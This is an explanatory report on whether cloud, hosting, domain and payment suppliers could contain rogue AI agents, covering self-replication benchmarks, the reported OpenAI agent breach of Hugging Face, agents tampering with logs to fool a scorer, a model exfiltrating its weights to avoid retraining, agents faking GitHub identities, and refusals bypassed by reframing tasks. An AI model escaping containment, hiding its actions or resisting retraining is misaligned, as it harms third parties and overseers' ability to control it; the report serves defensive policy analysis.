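# Cutting rogue AI agents off from computing power, hosting and payments

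## What a rogue agent needs, and the argument for cutting it off

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running a command, reading the result and picking the next command. A rogue agent is an AI system that acts over time on computers without the authority or effective control of any person responsible for it. Nobody can count on such an agent to stop when told. However capable its model, though, it runs on physical machines, and someone owns those machines, pays for their electricity and connects them to the internet. The companies that rent out processors, host servers, sell domain names and move money can refuse to serve it. The argument for cutting rogue agents off is that these refusals, backed by existing legal powers, could keep such agents small or shut them down. Police and companies have used much the same approach for two decades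 against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), spam, darknet markets and illicit finance.

The definition leaves out motive, which people dispute. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected to the word "rogue" because the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blamed negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but a hosting company deciding whether to cut off a customer has the same problem whether the agent is pursuing a goal of its own or a task its owner has forgotten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the second case, in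 which a few agents copy themselves, secure computing power and outlive their task, so that instances an organisation believes it has decommissioned keep running.

Nobody has yet reported a full escape by a rogue AI agent. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near, and lists two kinds of rogue activity that have already happened: breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment.

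### Where the model runs

The most capable models are mostly available only as a service. A program sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, the model there produces a reply, and the developer bills for the amount of text. An agent can therefore run without having its own copy of the model. The LessWrong discussion *Personality self-replicators* points out that such an agent has to copy only the few files that hold its identity, because anyone can download the surrounding software and the model stays on the developer's servers. This makes the agent easy to copy. In principle, the developer can also easily stop the copies by revoking the account they depend on.

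The developer must first find the agent's account. The developer sees the pattern of requests and the hosting company sees new servers and automated sign-ups, but plenty of ordinary software produces the same traces. The agent might also switch to another developer's service or to a model it can run itself. One participant thought open models were too weak at long tasks for the agent to rely on them, which would leave the few companies with strong models in a powerful position. Another, writing in early 2026, expected that advantage to last six to nine months.

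An open-weight model changes who can shut an agent down. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and once a developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software that lets the code run), all installed on another machine. If the agent rents that machine, the model's developer has no access to revoke, but the company renting it out can turn the agent off whenever it likes. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, told Gulf News that for an AI system in this position "there's no one to turn you off". That is too strong if taken literally, but his point is that the company either has a paying customer or doesn't know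 the agent is there.

The remaining possibility is an agent running on machines that it has stolen, or that it or someone acting for it owns. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype, built by researchers, that runs an open-weight model on its victims' own GPUs. If the machines are stolen, there is no rental contract to cancel, and the rightful owner has to notice the intruder. Machines the agent owns still need a building, electricity and an internet connection, each with its own supplier. A frontier developer's unpublished model could also run on rented, stolen or owned machines, but only after someone, or the agent itself, had got the weights out of the developer's systems.

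### The supplies, and what refusal looks like

*Processors.* A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Chip makers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI models. Most users rent GPUs by the hour from the cloud, meaning they use the internet to control computers in someone else's data centre. The providers are large general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds, which are smaller firms that mainly rent out AI processors. A provider can decline an order or suspend an account, which stops the model from running.

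*Storage and network connection.* The weights must be stored on a disk, usually the same provider's, and the provider can delete them or lock the customer out. A hosting company or internet service provider supplies the connection and an IP address, and can disconnect the machine. Other networks can also refuse to carry its traffic.

*Domain names.* A domain name is a readable address that the internet's directory system translates into a numerical one. A registry runs each ending, such as .com, and registrars sell the names under it. Either can suspend a name or redirect it to a sinkhole, a server that defenders control. A model doesn't need a domain name to produce text, but a name matters when scattered copies of an agent need to find a common command server or customers need to find what the agent is selling.

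*Accounts.* Email, cloud services, code repositories and model services all require users to sign up. A provider can refuse an agent by closing its account or by requiring a know-your-customer (KYC) check that the agent cannot pass, such as one that asks for a passport and a live face scan.

*Money.* A payment rail is a system for moving money, such as a card network, bank transfers or a blockchain. Banks and card companies can decline a payment or close an account, and the issuers of most stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency) can freeze tokens. Cryptocurrency in general is harder to block. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among cryptocurrency's characteristic features that people can open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Refusal then has to come from the exchanges that swap tokens for ordinary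 money, or from the sellers who accept them.

| | Calls a developer's model | Open weights on rented machines | Stolen or owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | The developer's GPUs, plus a cheap ordinary server | Rented GPUs | Victims' hardware, or purchased GPUs |
| Storage | A few small files | Tens of gigabytes to about a terabyte per copy | The same |
| Network | Constant access to the developer's service | The landlord's connection | The victim's connection, or a contract with a provider |
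| Domain names | Optional | Optional; useful for coordination | Optional; useful for coordination |
| Accounts | Model service and hosting | Cloud or neocloud | Few if stolen; power and internet if owned |
| Money | Fees per amount of text | Hourly rent | Little if stolen; purchase and electricity if owned |
| Who can end it | The developer | The landlord | The rightful owner, police, or utilities |

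### A monthly budget

The cost of renting is the simplest to calculate. The monthly bill is the number of copies multiplied by the GPUs per copy, the hours in a month and the hourly price per GPU. One A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, is enough for a useful agent. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* includes tests of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on a single A100. If an A100 rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour (an illustrative figure; actual prices vary with the supplier and contract length), one copy costs 720 to 1,440 dollars for a 30-day month of 720 hours, and 1,000 copies cost 0.72 to 1.44 million dollars.

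A person with an ordinary salary could afford to run one copy, but running a thousand requires the monthly income of a fair-sized business, received through payment systems whose operators may be looking for it. These figures exclude storage, data traffic and money lost when a provider closes a prepaid account.

A larger model raises the minimum an agent must spend on hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of a few can run it, and the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would just hold such a model, and two standard eight-GPU servers would hold it with some memory to spare. At the same assumed rent, those 16 GPUs would cost 11,520 to 23,040 dollars a month, and 1,000 such installations would cost 11.5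 to 23 million dollars a month.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the smartest current models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little infrastructure in the world could host them. This is hard to reconcile with Barnett's estimate of a few GPUs. Barnett's estimate seems more accurate for the leading open-weight models, whose size is public. Most developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes, and those models may be much larger. By a rough calculation on a forum for AI safety researchers, a model of about 10 terabytes would run on 20 eight-GPU servers. Renting those 160 GPUs would cost 115,200 to 230,400 dollars a month even at the A100 rate, and newer chips cost more.

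The cost per agent rises much less than these totals suggest, because one installation can serve many agents at once. In the same forum calculation, the 160 GPUs produce about 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for 300 agents at 50 tokens a second each. That brings the bill to roughly 400 to 800 dollars per agent, no more than the small model costs on its single A100. A rogue agent may therefore still be able to afford a frontier model, but it has to place one large, conspicuous order instead of many small ones, and fewer suppliers can fill that order.

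### The argument in six premises

The case for cutting agents off runs as follows.

1. A rogue agent depends on processors, storage, connections, accounts and money that it cannot produce for itself.
2. A few suppliers control most of the access to these resources.
3. The suppliers can tell which of their customers is the agent.
4. They can act faster than the agent moves or copies itself.
5. No country gives the agent lasting refuge.
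6. No decentralized substitute (a service run by many independent computers, with no company in charge) is good enough to replace what the suppliers refuse.

Therefore people using bounded tools can keep rogue agents small.

"Bounded" rules out remedies that would do more damage than most agents could. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme options, including using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to knock out electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet, and adds that even these might fail. The argument above relies only on suspending accounts, seizing domain names, freezing funds and obtaining court orders.

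For now, rogue agents appear to depend on data-centre hardware, though small devices may be a partial exception. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published experiments with models running on cheap Android TV boxes. By its estimate, a fleet of two million such devices would supply about as much computing for AI as 40 H100s (the successor to the A100), or five servers' worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Anthropic also warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. That would make small agents harder to eradicate but wouldn't give them much computing power.

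Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. But that figure describes shares of total computing power, and a rogue agent looking for 16 GPUs needs only a tiny fraction of the world's supply. Barnett also notes that the absolute number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

Identifying a rogue agent may be the step most likely to fail. Forum participants who imagined an escaped model on Amazon's cloud mostly agreed that Amazon could easily shut it down once someone had clearly identified it, but they were less sure that anyone would identify it. A provider has much less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and breaks no rule it can see than one who doesn't pay.

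The other three premises concern the speed of removal, refuge abroad and decentralized substitutes. If the average copy survives longer than it takes to replicate, removals cannot keep up, however willing the suppliers are. Thickstun raised the problem of refuge abroad when he imagined people shutting a model down in one place while it was "popping up over in Russia". Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only. If a company is behind such a project, it can refuse to serve an agent. Allen and colleagues also note that decentralized AI services still need rigorous cost comparisons with centralized ones.

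### Eliminating agents or limiting their scale

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post, set off a debate about most of these premises. It argued that agents able to copy themselves and adapt in the wild were a neglected danger, and that it would be too late to act once they existed. One side of the debate thought this overstated. On their view, an agent might well get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but suppliers can police payments for compute (computing power) relatively easily. Agents also become more visible the more work they do. And rogue agents would start with a tiny fraction of the processors that legitimate developers have, so they would fall behind unless the developers slowed down. If the world were organized enough to slow the developers, it could presumably restrict the agents too.

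The other side answered that GPUs are already spread among many owners, that many sellers ask buyers almost nothing, and that rogue agents split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells would be about as hard to eliminate as an insurgency or a hacker network. One participant reported having just rented three eight-GPU servers with no identity check. Together, the servers had more than enough memory for a 1-terabyte model. But the main defender of this position did not expect rogue agents to get 5 percent of the world's GPUs, and he thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. He claimed only that ending every operation might be very hard, even with a concerted effort.

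So the two sides differed more in tone than in substance, because they had different aims. Elimination requires the premises to hold almost without exception, since a single provider willing to host a copy can keep it running, and that copy can spread again. Limiting scale can work despite exceptions if they are small. If the suppliers who never refuse anyone have 2,000 GPUs between them to rent, they can house 2,000 copies of a single-GPU model or 125 copies of one that needs 16, and the agents cannot grow past that by renting. Similarly, if defenders removed 99 percent of the 1,000 copies in the budget above, they would have limited the agents' scale without eliminating them, because the remaining ten would cost 7,200 to 14,400 dollars a month, which a modest fraud could cover indefinitely.

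Whether limiting the number of copies is enough depends on what one copy can do. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely but be far from able to cause large-scale harm. For those, keeping the number of copies low would be enough. He worries about models that could cause a catastrophe themselves or do the research that leads to one. Even ten copies of such a model running on unmonitored servers could be too many.

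## What current agents have shown they can obtain

An agent would have to get its own machines, accounts and money to keep even one copy running without help. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, in mock environments. Since the summer of 2026, evidence has also come from real companies, because several organisations testing AI agents discovered that the agents had been acting against outsiders.

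### Buying computing power and passing checks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the benchmark RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025. The benchmark's 20 families of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing a model on new machines, and remaining on those machines. The tasks include passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to Palisade Research's summary of the results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families.

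That score measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 7 percent chance each time has a 52 percent chance over ten (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The score is a fair measure for a sign-up form that anyone can fill in repeatedly, but it overstates the agent's chances with a bank that blocks an applicant after the first bad document.

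AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining compute and money than at installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to it. This is a difficulty for anyone relying on suppliers to refuse service, since most refusals would come when an agent tries to obtain compute and money.

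But these were simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it.

AISI's averages don't show how often models passed the identity checks in particular, so a check that compares a passport with a live face may still be a serious obstacle.

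### Copying onto another machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the copying steps as a single task. They gave each of 32 AI systems access to a second simulated machine and told it to replicate itself, without explaining how. The copy had to answer queries and keep working if the original stopped. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70 percent at 123 billion.

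Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models, because copies of an agent that calls a closed model still depend on the developer's servers.

In May 2026 Palisade made the task harder by requiring the agent to break into the second machine before installing anything on it. That machine ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw. Palisade gave the agent a single prompt to get in, find login details, and install a model together with the software that lets it act as an agent. Palisade counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

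| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
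| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The samples are small, so Qwen3.6-27B's 16 successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 22 to 47 percent. The number of refusals also overstates the protection they offer, because Palisade could often get past them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

For most models, breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got full control of the target in all 36 attempts, but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got full control in 35 attempts, transferred the weights in all 35 and produced a working copy in 29. So the weakness AISI saw at the installation stage in mid-2025 had mostly disappeared in the best model Palisade tested by early 2026, at least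 on machines this easy.

Palisade also ran a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started Qwen3.6-27B only on the first machine. The agent broke into the second, installed itself and passed on its prompt, and each new copy did the same to the next machine. Making three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, within Palisade's general range of 30 to 60 minutes per copy. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

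This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work. In the simulated version, excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Each later stage began from a copy that had already succeeded, so a line of copies with one attempt per target would get through all three about once in a thousand runs (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). Copies outside a laboratory could try again or try many targets at once.

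The larger reservation is that Palisade prepared the targets for the agent. It equipped them with suitable GPUs, told the agent where they were and left their login details where the agent could find them after breaking in. The targets had none of the defences a company would normally run, such as intrusion detection. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the lab is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into, which it didn't test.

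Defenders could in principle detect the copying from large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. The first two are weak signs at companies that work with AI, which move large models and start new model servers every day. Palisade compares its 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the security firm Mandiant's median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. Nobody was trying to remove Palisade's copies, so the experiment does not show how long they would survive if someone did.

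### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test of their hacking ability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Some of the later ones come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

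- **26 May:** Agents in earlier training runs reach the open internet. An OpenAI team notices unauthorized access around this time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. Testing resumes two days later.
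- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **10 July:** An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them with other agents.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, run their own code on 41 servers and download four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its own data.
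- **19 July:** An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it starts revoking credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it has found. Hugging Face has already done so because the attackers used them, and OpenAI realizes that the attackers were its own agents.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.

OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them more easily than anyone else. It raised the alert that exposed them 11 days after they got back on the internet. It had seen parts of the problem weeks before, and it concedes in its report that some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response. The failure on 27 June is particularly relevant to cutting agents off, because the monitoring worked and the responders found the right test but didn't think it was serious enough to stop.

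Hugging Face reported about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. In Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI says that much of the work inside Hugging Face happened within 13 hours. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

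The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They relayed traffic and prepared the attack through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. Reuters identified a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, as one of those affected. Modal said the customer had left an application open to the public and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. The agents also used public web tools to share text and files and take screenshots, and they coordinated their attack through ordinary public services.

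Identity checks at sign-up would have done little against any of this. The four accounts already belonged to someone, who may well have passed whatever check the service required. To catch the agents, a provider would have had to notice an existing customer behaving oddly. Defenders also had no single command server to seize, because the agents coordinated across services that thousands of other people use.

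The agents never had to find or pay for processors to run their own models, though, because OpenAI did both. The attack shows that agents can get accounts, storage and a place to run commands by taking them from other people. It didn't test whether they could rent GPUs on their own.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI in its own defence. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's model Fable 5, whose safeguards failed to identify Hugging Face as the victim. It then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

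### Negligence, and agents doing what they were told

Some of the sceptics quoted earlier blamed negligence for the attack, and much of the timeline supports them. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that in some cases "the front door was left open", according to *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of the CNBC report. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as of security.

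The agents were also pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI had told them to solve a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the answers. METR and Redwood, who had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, disagree. They found that the agents could already produce the answers, spent most of their effort making the automated scorer accept them as legitimate, and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

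This fairly corrects accounts of a machine trying to get free. But METR and Redwood also describe a large effort by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so agents with a mundane goal may still hide what they are doing. These agents were hiding from the scorer, but the tampering would also have misled a provider reading the same logs.

Researchers have seen models try to copy themselves without a direct order, though only in tests that gave them a reason to. Pan and colleagues report that in some cases an agent working on another task successfully copied itself after learning that people meant to shut it down. Palisade cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5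 percent in the control condition. AISI had found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025.

### Other disclosures in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, other organisations reviewed their records. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its hacking evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, provided by an outside firm called Irregular, connected to the internet. One model recognized that its target was real and continued, another recognized this but then decided it was wrong, and the newest stopped. In early August OpenAI said that the same had happened when Irregular tested its models.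 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta had reported real-world hacking by its models in pre-deployment tests.

AISI's own case is more directly relevant to accounts. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of about 8 percent of runs can't be compared with Anthropic's 3 in 141,006, because most of Anthropic's tests presumably had no working internet connection.

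The AISI agents opened new accounts as well as using existing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six providers of domain-name and connection services, solving four CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups) in the process, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A Mythos 5 agent created several false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used one to vouch for malicious code that another had submitted. In a separate run, an agent left its GitHub login in public, and agents in later runs found and used it, so banning one agent's account does little if the next agent can take over another.

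These sign-ups are better evidence than sign-ups on a simulated form, because real companies accepted them. But they don't show that an agent can pass a passport check or open a bank account.

People stopped the agents once they saw them. A GitHub user flagged the submitted code as malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI received a security alert on 28 July, after an agent connected through the anonymity network Tor, and shut the runs down within about an hour. It then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

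AISI could act within an hour because the agents were running on its own machines. A copy on rented hardware elsewhere would have kept running after AISI shut the test down.

### Paying for its own upkeep

None of these agents paid for the computers it ran on. Palisade rented the machines for its chain, and OpenAI and AISI provided the computing power for the agents they were testing. Stolen accounts and free services can support an attack for a few days, but an independent agent would need GPUs for as long as it ran.

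RepliBench tests some of the necessary skills, but buying compute in a simplified test doesn't establish that an agent could earn enough to keep renting it month after month. The agent would need income that got past fraud checks and a way to spend it on compute before the next bill was due. The Palisade agent avoided paying for compute by taking over machines, but nobody was trying to take them back. A more informative experiment would give an agent a small budget and real suppliers, and have a separate team try to cut it off.

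## How a cloud provider can identify and shut off a customer

A cloud provider can stop a rented machine within moments, whatever is running on it, but working out which machine to stop is much harder. Most proposals and laws on checking cloud customers are aimed at companies training very large models and Chinese firms looking for restricted chips, so they would rarely catch an agent that rents a single GPU.

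### Opening an account and losing it

A customer first opens an account, usually with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The provider sets a quota on how many machines the account may run, and often keeps the GPU quota low until the customer asks for more. The customer then orders a machine through the provider's control system, the software that assigns hardware to customers. Either a person on a web page or a program can place the order, so an agent that already has an account can rent machines without human help.

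The control system checks the account's credentials and quota, finds a server with free capacity and starts a virtual machine, an isolated share of the server that behaves like a separate computer. It then attaches a disk, assigns an IP address and starts billing. Some providers rent out whole servers instead. The customer then controls all the software on the server, but the provider still controls its electricity and network connection.

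The provider uses the same control system to shut the customer off. A careful shutdown has four steps:

1. The provider suspends the account and revokes its keys, so that nobody can use them to order replacement machines.
2. It disconnects the running machines from the network.
3. It takes a snapshot, which is a copy of each machine's disk and, where possible, its memory.
4. It stops the machines and keeps the snapshots for investigators.

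If the provider stops a machine before copying its memory, it loses whatever the agent never saved to disk. That could include passwords and messages from other copies of the agent, which can lead investigators to accounts at other companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) rated account suspension as highly feasible and already in wide use. A provider can also take milder measures, such as stopping one task or reducing the customer's capacity while it investigates. But Heim and colleagues, who wrote the paper, thought providers could not yet cut off a particular model wherever it was running, because that would mean looking at customers' code or data. A provider that catches one copy of an agent can therefore close the account running it, but has no simple way to find other copies on its servers.

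### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with providers to work out what information cloud providers hold. The last column of the table applies their findings to a rogue agent.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would reveal about a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Often | Who the agent claims to be |
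| Hardware ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | How large its operation is at this provider |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at some cost in speed | Whether it is training a model or running one |
| GPU and memory activity | At some providers | Partly, probably at some cost in speed | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and model weights | Not normally | Not applicable | What it is actually doing |

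A provider would have to inspect a customer's code and data to be sure whether the customer is a rogue agent, but providers design their services so that they can't routinely do this. Businesses keep medical records and trade secrets on rented machines and would go elsewhere if the provider's staff could read this information. Some newer hardware hides a customer's work from the provider altogether.

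Usage patterns can still give some indication of what a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite software that used only measurements such as GPU activity to identify, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten types of AI model a machine was running. Other researchers got similar results on other kinds of computing from power use alone. But the researchers mostly ran the programs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real customers vary much more. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

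Even a perfect version of this software would show only that a customer is running a language model, which is an ordinary reason to rent a GPU. A rogue agent running an open-weight model would look much like a shop using the same model to answer its customers. The agent would stand out more if it scanned other networks or kept opening new accounts, but an agent that quietly did paid work might do neither.

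### Proposals for checking customers

Banks have had to verify their customers' identities for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power. A provider would verify the customer company and the people who ultimately own or control it, ask what the computing power was for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

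In a footnote, they consider that a customer might be an AI model behaving like a computer worm and seeking more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They recommend that providers make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their scheme would apply only to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, which they estimate cost 50 million dollars. At the higher of the rents assumed earlier, that sum would keep a single-GPU agent running for nearly 3,000 years. The paper also excludes the computing power needed to run models rather than train them.

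Starting with the largest customers was practical because anyone spending tens of millions of dollars normally has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about them. Someone renting one GPU may never deal with a human employee. Egan and Heim suggested detailed checks on the largest customers and light ones on everyone else. Only the light checks could affect a small rogue agent.

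Heim and colleagues also focused on the largest AI developers, but their case for keeping records applies to customers of any size. If a victim reports an attack from a particular IP address at a particular time, the provider can check its records to see which account was using the address, who paid for the account and what else it rented. This works even if nobody noticed anything wrong when the customer signed up.

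*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifying the agent as well as the customer. Each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information about it, partly to make clear whom to contact when a malfunctioning system needs shutting down. This could help a lot with an agent that its owner has forgotten, since a provider could use the identifier to find the owner. It would do little against an agent that discarded its identifier and posed as a person or an ordinary program. Providers also can't refuse all automated customers that lack an identifier, because ordinary programs order cloud machines all the time.

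### What governments have adopted

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for much of the cloud industry. The rule would cover US companies that rent out computing resources on which customers can run their own software, and foreign resellers of those services, according to the law firm DWT (2024). It might also cover content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, according to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues). The full text, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, includes free trials and sets no minimum amount of computing power for the identity checks, so in principle they would apply even to a customer renting one GPU.

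The rule targets foreign customers. Before opening an account for one, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would also need a policy on when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer's identity. The rule would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to check a customer's claim to be American, but an agent working through a real American could pass that check.

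Providers would also have to report each year how often they failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they refused to open an account. These figures would have been useful evidence on whether suppliers can recognize bad customers. Breaking the rule could cost a provider $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule by the end of 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published in 2026 by a company with an interest in identity checks, still treats the final rule as forthcoming. By then, President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, but the other, his own 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, remained.

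The department has instead introduced customer checks through its control over chip exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies can seek case-by-case approval to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. To qualify, they must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. They must also list remote users located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

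A broader export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Suppliers must ask how the data centre screens its customers, and the data centre may need to ask about its customers' customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt.

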